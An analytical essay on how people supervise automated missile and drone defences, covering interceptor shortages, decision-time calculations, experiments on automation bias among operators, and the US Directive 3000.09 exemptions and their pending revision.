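Makers claim more automation than armies report from the field. In 2025 United24, Ukraine's state fundraising platform, promoted an AI-aimed turret called Sky Sentinel as needing almost no human involvement. When the defence ministry listed the forces behind its October 2026 results, it named aircraft, missile units, jamming units, mobile fire groups (crews with guns on trucks) and "unmanned systems operators", but gave no separate figure for automatic turrets. The list is only weak evidence about the software in each weapon, since an "operator" might steer a drone all the way or just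 launch it. Still, it suggests that people remain involved in most engagements.

Ukraine has expanded its use of interceptor drones very quickly. They flew nearly 55 per cent more combat missions in March 2026 than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The paper gives no total for missions flown, so we cannot tell how often an interceptor succeeds. It also reports that Russia responded by launching jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

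Jet-powered drones are harder for interceptors to catch, and they also leave pilots less time to look at the target. Suppose an interceptor flies at 80 metres per second and its camera can show what the target is from a kilometre away. If it chases a propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second, it closes the gap at 30 metres per second, and the pilot has 33 seconds to look. The interceptor can't catch a jet-powered drone flying at 140 metres per second from behind, so it has to meet the drone head-on. They approach each other at 220 metres per second, and the pilot has less than five seconds. The decision window for a gun or missile crew also shrinks, from 348 seconds in the earlier slow-drone example to about 116. Faster interceptors could catch the drone from behind, but in a head-on approach they would give the pilot even less time.

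Ukraine has nevertheless become better at shooting down jet-powered drones. On 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said it was stopping 80 per cent of them, up from 66 per cent in October, and called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation", according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. We cannot tell from these rates alone whether faster interceptors, more aircraft or better homing software made the difference.

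### Which threats to let through

Crews in these wars have also had to decide whether a real threat is worth an interceptor. By 30 March 2026 the Gulf states had used at least 2,400 interceptors, close to their known prewar stocks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). That is about two for each of the nearly 1,200 ballistic missiles Iran had fired at those states, or somewhat fewer if some interceptors were fired at drones. By late July a think tank estimated that the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by about 65 per cent, according to ABC News's *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026).

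American forces then began letting some missiles and drones through. NBC News reported this, and an unnamed American official later confirmed it in Turse's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (2026). The official said commanders did this only when they judged that a strike would not endanger American lives, which does not explain how they weigh the lives of people who live near the bases. CENTCOM would not discuss the number or scale of the strikes, so outsiders cannot check how often the commanders were right.

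A crew can sometimes save more lives by keeping an interceptor for a later missile. Suppose a battery has one interceptor left, which works equally well against any missile. An approaching missile would kill one person on average. There is a 60 per cent chance that another, aimed at a barracks where it would kill five, will arrive before more interceptors are delivered. Keeping the interceptor would save three times as many lives on average as firing it now (0.6 × 5 = 3, against 1), so the crew should hold fire. If the chance of the second missile is only 10 per cent, the crew should shoot, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1.

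The inputs are hard to get right. The crew must predict where the first missile will land, but the same official told Turse that some Iranian missiles can steer in flight, which makes an early prediction much less reliable. The crew or its commanders must also guess what the enemy will send later. Commanders can set the values and the minimum reserve in advance, but someone has to revise them as stocks fall.

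Ukraine has the most extreme shortage of interceptors. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Frontline Data Lab's estimate works out at about 120 incoming ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month. At two interceptors per incoming missile, 12 are enough to engage six, or 5 per cent, which is close to the 8 per cent that Ukraine intercepted. The low rate is therefore mostly due to this shortage, and faster software or quicker approval would do little to raise it.

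The shortage of interceptors also makes false alarms more harmful. In 2018, Iron Dome fired about 20 interceptors at machine-gun bullets. If a Ukrainian Patriot battery made the same mistake, it would use up about seven weeks of the country's supply, and people would later die in missile strikes that those interceptors might have stopped. A review that prevents wasted shots can therefore save lives even when no friendly aircraft is in danger.

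The SM-2 missiles that American ships fired in the Red Sea cost around 2 million dollars each and the SM-6 about 4 million, but McLane said that captains were not thinking about the price and should not be. This is sound advice for a captain with a missile one minute away, but only as long as somebody ashore can replace the missiles the ship fires.

### Golden Dome and interception soon after launch

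Golden Dome is the planned American missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could become more automated as a threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior officers also expect artificial intelligence to play a key role in command and control, which could mean anything from sorting data to choosing targets. The first large tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Such tests can show that an order reaches an interceptor quickly, but they can't show whether a person would have time to judge it.

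Orbital interceptors would attack a missile while its engines are still burning, when it is bright and easy to find and has not yet released warheads or decoys. This leaves very little time to decide whether to fire. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and form a track, and the nearest interceptor is 500 kilometres away and averages 5 kilometres per second. Its flight takes 100 seconds, which leaves 35 seconds for a decision. If the nearest interceptor is 700 kilometres away, it would have to launch before the track exists. The same is true at 500 kilometres if the attacker builds a missile that burns for only 120 seconds.

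In a large attack, 200 missiles might rise within that half-minute. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that a human would not have time to decide on each shot, and the arithmetic supports this. A commander might still approve a group of shots at once, but 35 seconds is little time to check that none of the targets is a rocket carrying a satellite. Officers would therefore need to check launch notices beforehand and write exceptions for those launches into the rules.

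Guetlein's plan is reasonable in that false alarms matter most when there are few real threats, but a surprise attack begins in peacetime. The first missiles' engines could burn out while officials were deciding whether to leave the peacetime setting. Unless intelligence gives earlier warning, the government must either accept that this layer will miss the first salvo or allow some automatic fire even in peacetime.

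Gopalaswamy and Dant work in the industry and support Golden Dome, but they object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. An enemy might also learn what moves it. They say the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but no contract so far covers the rules that connect them. They suggest Israel's civil defence warnings as a model, since a radar detection can trigger these in seconds under rules that people wrote and rehearsed in advance. The comparison is useful for the method but understates the stakes, because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception could destroy another country's rocket and look like an act of war.

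### The case for automation

McLane said that the destroyer USS *Spruance* shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones in one fight. If each of the six missiles had only an even chance of hitting an undefended ship, all six would miss less than 2 per cent of the time. Several hundred sailors serve on such a ship. No crew could have tracked those missiles and timed the interceptors by hand, so automation very probably saved lives there, as it very probably did against the ballistic missiles over Israel and the Gulf.

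These successes are strong evidence for automating detection, tracking, aiming and timing, but much weaker evidence for removing a person's consent to fire. The *Mason*'s captain decided within 15 seconds and his ship survived. Ukraine stops about nine in ten propeller-driven Shaheds with a defence that still relies heavily on gunners and pilots. The case for automatic fire is strongest against salvos of fast missiles, where, by the earlier calculation, there is no time for even one review. The Gulf states may well have used automatic fire with great success, but they have not published which modes their batteries were in.

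The public record still doesn't show how often operators stop a bad shot or how often they refuse a good one, the two figures assumed in the earlier calculation of a review's value. It also doesn't show how many friendly tracks the computer briefly labelled hostile. The US Navy probably has much of this information for its own ships. McLane said that ships now send terabytes of data ashore after an engagement and that analysts process it within 48 hours, compared with about 40 days at the start of the campaign. Analysts use the data to correct software and to teach crews which buttons to press. They could also use it to measure how often crews overruled the system and whether the crews were right.

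## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Experimenters decide when the machine is wrong, so they can measure how often people stop a bad shot or refuse a good one. But most participants are students or members of the public, who work for an hour or less and know that nobody will die if they make a mistake.

### Early work on command tasks

Much of the basic research is 15 to 30 years old. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published an experiment in which 18 people used computer aids to match friendly units to enemy targets. One aid only organised the information, while others recommended whom to engage. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Correct advice sped up decisions. When the 80 per cent aid made an error, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended an action than if it had only organised the information. The task resembles assigning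 weapons more than identifying aircraft, and no navy would buy an aid with a 20 per cent error rate, but the result suggests that operators need to see the underlying data as well as the recommendation.

In the same year, Cummings and Guerlain reported a test of 42 US Navy personnel who redirected simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles to urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their awareness of the situation and their scores on three performance measures fell significantly. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

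If that threshold also holds in air defence, the earlier staffing estimates are too low. An operator who reviews five subsonic missiles in a 51-second window works almost without a pause. An operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time would work for 36 seconds of that window, enough for three reviews, so 20 missiles would require seven operators instead of four.

In a 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked manually, approved each of the computer's proposals (consent), or let it act unless they objected (veto). The computer was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for others. Performance was clearly better with consent than with either alternative. The study is weak evidence about missile batteries because it tested only twelve people, and they were controlling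 surveillance drones, but more recent aircraft-identification experiments have not repeated the comparison.

Dutch researchers came closer to real air defence by testing naval officers on a simulated combat system. Each track could have its own level of automation. The officer could handle it manually, the computer could act only with the officer's consent or unless the officer vetoed the action, or the computer could handle it fully automatically. The computer took over more of the work as an officer became busier. De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx reported in 2010 that this improved performance and reduced the workload officers felt, though few officers took part.

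### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

The largest experiment on friend-or-foe decisions, reported by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, using a guide to its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

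People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied modestly with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points.

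Switching is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because it includes taking good advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser. The effect of time pressure also cannot be isolated, because the harder rounds always came last and more of the aircraft was hidden in them.

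In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent.

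Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates for wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Even these may understate the influence of wrong advice, since participants whose first answer already agreed with it had nothing to change.

The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are weak evidence that distrust was far more common than overtrust. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and their totals roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably rounds in which the participant's first answer was correct and the advice agreed with it.

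The cadets did better than the public, but military education may not be the reason. They had volunteered, took the test three years later, and were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment partly corrects for this initial difference in skill, but not for differences that nobody measured.

In both experiments, participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice. A Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first and may never form an independent opinion. Automation bias could therefore be much stronger at a real console.

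A larger military study, *Black Box Warfare*, found the opposite tendency. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI system that supports decisions about targets. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good. The aversion was especially strong when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations of the advice reduced it.

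Those participants were deciding whether to attack, and an officer who refuses a strike can often reconsider it later, whereas a ship's crew that refuses to fire on an incoming missile may not get another chance. The Israeli results are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey AI, but the experiments did not test whether the same soldiers would be as sceptical when under attack themselves.

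### Accepting wrong advice

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When it wrongly prompted them to act, they followed the prompt about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them showed it was wrong. When it gave no alert for an event, they missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid.

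Psychologists call it an error of commission when an operator obeys a wrong prompt, such as by firing at a friendly jet because the screen labels it a missile. They call it an error of omission when an operator misses something because no prompt came, such as by overlooking a drone because the system raised no alert. Requiring consent before firing gives the operator a chance to prevent errors of commission but does nothing about errors of omission.

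People make both errors partly because relying on a label saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. A label can also change how people see the other evidence. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* who misreported the airliner's altitude may have made a similar error, although his expectation came from other people.

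### Losing awareness

An operator can also fail by losing track of what is happening, even without receiving bad advice. To classify an aircraft by hand, a person must read its speed, height and course and compare them with those of other traffic. If the computer does this, the operator can watch the labels change for hours without forming a picture of the airspace.

Engineers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, then leave a person to recognise when the machine is wrong. Recognising an error requires knowledge of the situation that the person no longer gains by doing the task. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call this a "Catch-22" in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Hawley's observations of Patriot crews fit this explanation.

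Loss of awareness and automation bias need different remedies. A warning not to trust the computer might help an operator who is about to accept a doubtful label, but it would do little for one who does not know that a friendly aircraft is due back or that the radar has stopped updating a track.

### Regaining control too late

An operator who notices a problem still needs time to deal with it. Suppose the operator realises 40 seconds into a 51-second window that a track may be friendly, and needs 15 seconds to check the flight plan and the IFF equipment. If the system fires unless vetoed, the operator must either veto the shot or let it go ahead before finishing the check. If the system fires only with consent, it waits for the operator, but if the track turns out to be a missile, it is too late for a useful launch.

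In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them perform worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Few of the experiments involved weapons, but air defence systems also go beyond analysis when they rank threats and propose shots.

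Some defences leave no time to regain control. Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at Britain's defence laboratory, accept in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that real-time supervision may be impossible for point defences, which protect a single ship or site. People must then rely on preset engagement rules and other decisions made beforehand.

### Why reliable machines make rare errors harder to catch

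In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a computer monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the computer missed. They caught about 82 per cent of these when the computer's reliability alternated between high and low, but only about 33 per cent when it stayed constant. People with no other tasks caught nearly all of them, so inattention depended on competing work as well as trust. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote in the West Point paper, also found across several studies that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

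People are more likely to miss rare targets even when no computer is involved. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, which is sensible when there is nothing to find but makes them miss more of the targets that do appear. The crew of the *Gettysburg* had less excuse for assuming that their system was working and would have recognised friendly jets, because their equipment had been failing for weeks.

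A more reliable computer can be safer even when its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system mislabels 100 tracks in 1,000 and its operators catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 get through. Another system mislabels one track in 1,000 and its operators catch only 20 per cent of the errors, so an average of 0.8 get through. The first system lets through 25 times as many errors, but the second system's operators provide less protection when their computer makes a mistake.

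Laboratories can hardly study this problem at realistic error rates. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, each participant accepted or rejected 30 automated alerts about suspicious targets at each of four levels of reliability. At the highest level, 90 per cent, each person would have seen about three errors. At the error rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier for Patriot, a participant who spent ten seconds on each track would see an average of one error in about 28 hours of work.

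### Time pressure and the number of tracks

Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that it does in that task, as its title indicates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites studies on both sides, including one by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Hurried people may rely on advice more because they have no time to check it, or less because they have no time to read it. The effect probably depends on how quickly they can do the task without help, and an operator facing a supersonic missile can do very little without it.

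The number of tracks has a clearer effect, and it should influence which ones the computer passes to a person. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports two experiments in which people classified targets on a simulated radar screen under a time limit. The first measured their rates of correct and false detections when they had 6, 9, 12 or 15 targets to classify. In the second, the computer referred some decisions to people, and a method that chose the targets for which human judgement would help most did better than one that ignored the data on each target. The samples were small, with usable data from 18 participants in the first experiment and 14 in the second.

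The benefit of referring a track to the operator is the computer's chance of error minus the operator's, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do. If the computer is 30 per cent likely to be wrong about one track and a lightly loaded operator 10 per cent likely, referral lowers the chance of error by 20 percentage points. If the computer is 1 per cent likely to be wrong about another track, referring it raises the chance by 9 points. The operator's error rate increases as more tracks arrive, and once it reaches 30 per cent, referring even the first track does no good.

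This supports asking operators to review a few doubtful tracks instead of approving everything. But the method fails when the system misclassifies a track with high confidence. The Tornado shot down in 2003 met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so a system that referred only doubtful tracks might never have referred it to an operator.

### How to judge a remedy

A remedy can make operators better at telling good advice from bad, or it can simply make them more suspicious. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of correct recommendations that an operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. The operator's ability to tell them apart is

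*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A second measure, *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2, shows how readily the operator agrees with the machine, with lower values meaning more agreement. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment on letting users choose how much the automation explains, uses both measures.

The reviewer in the earlier Iraq example accepted 95 per cent of correct recommendations and 25 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.3. Suppose a lecture on automation bias makes this reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, so *d*′ stays the same. If the reviewer then accepts only 5 per cent of wrong recommendations, acceptance of correct ones falls to 75 per cent. In a raid of 200 missiles, the reviewer would block about 50 correct shots instead of ten.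 A study that reported only the drop in mistaken engagements would make the lecture look like a success.

### Showing confidence and evidence

Operators can make better decisions when they are told how reliable a system is. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a simulated combat identification aid that recognised friendly soldiers by a coded reply and labelled everyone else "unknown". An aircraft that sends no IFF reply is ambiguous in the same way. Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work out its reliability themselves. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter found that instructor pilots in a simulator had fewer stalls in icing, and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response, when a display kept them updated on the computer's confidence in its diagnosis.

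However, the confidence a system displays has to be accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were advised by a "tested" system as by an "untested" one (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Advice from both was equally likely to be wrong, so the description carried no real information, although Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A missile battery that displayed "98 per cent hostile" for a track it had misread could make its crew less likely to check.

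Explanations made the Israeli participants more willing to use AI advice and more thoughtful about it, but the West Point paper cites research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations increased misplaced trust. A short statement of which sensor caused a track's label to change gives the operator something to check, unlike a general assurance that the track "matches a missile profile".

*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of drone defences to recommend that a single action should point a camera at a track and bring up the latest image, track history and radio data together. In a surge, the display should cluster low-priority tracks, combine repeated alerts and show which data are out of date. These changes would save time and give the operator independent evidence. But the advice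 comes from observing many different systems, not from a controlled comparison, so we do not know how many wrong shots it would prevent. Clustering also makes it easier to overlook a friendly aircraft among the drones.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants liked the measures less than simple explanations. A crew could use the method against slow drones, but would rarely have time to use it against a supersonic missile.

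### Adaptive automation and training with machine errors

The Dutch naval system adjusted automation to an officer's workload. In 2009, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested a related idea with people who supervised several simulated drones and ground vehicles. Automatic target recognition switched on only when a person began to miss changes on the display. People noticed more changes and had a lower workload with this method than when the automation was always on.

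In air defence, such a system would hand more decisions to the computer when the raid was heaviest, which is when operators most need help but are least able to notice a bad decision. They might also lose track of which tasks were theirs and which were the computer's. Such confusion can be dangerous. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to ready status, apparently without realising that the batteries would then fire. It would be safer to automate sorting and camera pointing as the workload rises, and leave the authority to fire where commanders had set it.

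Operators can also practise with automation that is set up to fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the computer give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail. But they did not check everything, and some people still followed a wrong diagnosis.

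The errors need to be varied but fairly rare. If half of all training tracks are false, crews may become too suspicious of tracks in a real raid. Hawley and colleagues listed training for unreliable automation among the Army's unresolved problems in 2006.

### Do the results carry over to trained crews?

Trained people with a stake in the outcome may be less prone to automation bias than most laboratory volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence used experts working on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to study the advice carefully. Where experts did realistic tasks and still showed bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

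According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. People who work with a reliable system for a long time may come to believe they don't need to watch it. This is a particular concern for air defence crews, who may serve for months before the system makes a serious mistake.

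Realistic studies of trained operators are still uncommon. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which were done in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings. Joseph Lyons, a senior scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, said in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that all earlier work on whether distrust of one drone spreads to others had come from laboratories. His team studied the question with experienced fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator, but only 13 took part.

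*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) describes an exercise in which the Air Force also brought serving air battle managers together with AI developers. Breaking Defense (2026), in *Networks & Digital Warfare*, reports on an Air Force experiment whose organisers deliberately put operators under stress and demanded immediate plans. These conditions are more realistic than a quiet laboratory, but making a good battle plan quickly is a different skill from noticing that one track in a raid is friendly.

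Real attacks also differ from experiments in ways that could make supervision better or worse. Crews work in teams, so a colleague may catch an operator's error or repeat it, as several people did on the *Vincennes*. Fear may make an operator more careful about a shot that could kill friendly forces, or quicker to fire at something that could kill the operator. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it will fail in combat.

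A more useful test would put complete crews through long, mostly quiet watches in their own simulators, with rare system errors they had not been warned about. Some crews would have to approve each shot, others could only veto shots, and every crew would face raids of several sizes. The researchers would count the enemy missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft hit. The study would be expensive because rare errors require many hours of testing, but armed forces already pay for the simulators and much of the crews' time.

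## Military rules and the dispute over a treaty

The experiments suggest that people who supervise a reliable machine often miss its rare mistakes. American policy nevertheless relaxes its checks on defensive weapons when a person supervises them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before troops receive it. Missile and drone defences can skip this review if an operator can step in.

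### The exemption for supervised defences

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive, exempts a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself if it meets all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises it and can stop an engagement;
- it engages "materiel", which means equipment, not people;
- it provides local defence;
- it intercepts time-critical attacks or saturation attacks;
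- it protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

The exemption includes networked defence, so the weapon can be some distance from what it protects. It clearly covers a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a destroyer and a Patriot battery guarding an air base against a missile salvo. Systems that fire only with an operator's consent do not need the review either, because the directive classes them as semi-autonomous.

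Other cases are less clear. "Installations with personnel" describes a base better than a city, so a battery that defends a city may not qualify. The directive doesn't define "time-critical", and the term is hard to apply to a lone drone that leaves its operator nearly six minutes to decide, as in the earlier timing example. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would destroy missiles soon after launch, perhaps thousands of kilometres from the United States. That is hardly local defence, so interceptors that selected their own targets would probably need the senior review.

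An exempt weapon still has to pass realistic tests and a legal review. The armed services must certify that its operators have the right training, and officials must record why the exemption applies. Commanders need senior approval to use the weapon in ways the exemption does not cover. If the military urgently needs a weapon that is not exempt, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review that exempt weapons skip.

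The supervision condition is the weakest. The operator must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but need not have time to judge each shot. Against the supersonic missile in the earlier example, the crew had 8 seconds for a review that takes 10. They could still switch the system off after it had hit the wrong aircraft, and an official who considered the loss of one aircraft acceptable could call that adequate supervision.

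### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The standard doesn't require constant control or human approval of each shot. Since it covers commanders as well as operators, an officer can supply some of the judgement beforehand by writing preset engagement rules.

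The directive is more specific about design and training. Operators must understand what the system can and cannot do. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system does. If the system can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Patriot would have had difficulty meeting these requirements in 2003, when soldiers knew little about its settings and an officer apparently did not realise that readying a launcher would fire it.

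The directive also covers friendly fire, because an "unintended engagement" includes force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The armed services must reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive expressly does not require them to avoid all risk by never firing. This is sensible for a defence, since holding fire can also kill people. But the directive sets no numerical limit, so a system that fires at one friendly aircraft in 100 and one that fires at one in 10,000 could both pass.

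Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 directive and later worked on the West Point experiment, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The protection it offers therefore depends on how strictly officials apply its review process, which outsiders can seldom check. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

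### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new version, though it may have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to the rules for supervised defences, and any changes to their exemption are unknown.

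Trump's memorandum doesn't mention air defence. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to make sure that people can monitor and correct AI systems. A faster senior review would make little difference to systems that are already exempt from it. Weaker rules on testing and training would matter much more, because those rules are the main safeguards these systems still have.

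Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions a week after Trump signed the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He asked about software that only recommends targets as well as weapons that choose their own. Including the software is useful because crews confirmed some of Patriot's mistaken targets in 2003. He also asked whether an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Flying decoys near an airway might be enough to make an air defence battery cause such an accident.

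Some analysts want the revision to cover more than launchers and missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct other weapons to attack them. In air defence, that definition would include the network that assigns one threat to a ship and another to a land battery, even if the ship and the battery had each qualified for the exemption.

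Just Security calls for a clearer limit on the "specific target group" that an operator may approve at once. Its example is a tank formation that scatters before the attacking drones arrive. An air defence operator could face the same problem within seconds. If the operator approves a group of 20 missiles and the computer then confuses one of their tracks with a passing jet's, it is unclear whether the approval still covers that track.

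### Congress and the counter-drone guidance

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a more detailed framework in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that weapons would have to allow supervision, give operators a way to stop them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These reports could begin to show how often operators catch a mistaken shot. The quality of the data would depend on honest reporting and on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

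The House draft left more to the Pentagon, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the draft would extend the directive to mission planning. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise between the two chambers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. Committee drafts often change in such negotiations, so the June framework shows what senators wanted but may not match what the law will require.

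Congress had already addressed waivers of the directive in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists under the heading "Notification of waivers". But a supervised missile defence that qualifies for the exemption needs no waiver, so Congress would not learn about it from such notices.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November pushes officials to move faster. They must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the joint task force on drones, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A spokesperson for the task force had already said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026). Lawyers must now send their completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel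 through the task force's legal adviser.

The memo addresses a real imbalance, because an official who refuses a request avoids blame for an accident, while nobody may connect the refusal with a drone that later gets through. However, Vincent describes no similar record of approvals that led to a mistaken shot. If an official delays a request because a laser would point towards an airway, the log records the delay as a risk even if it prevented an accident.

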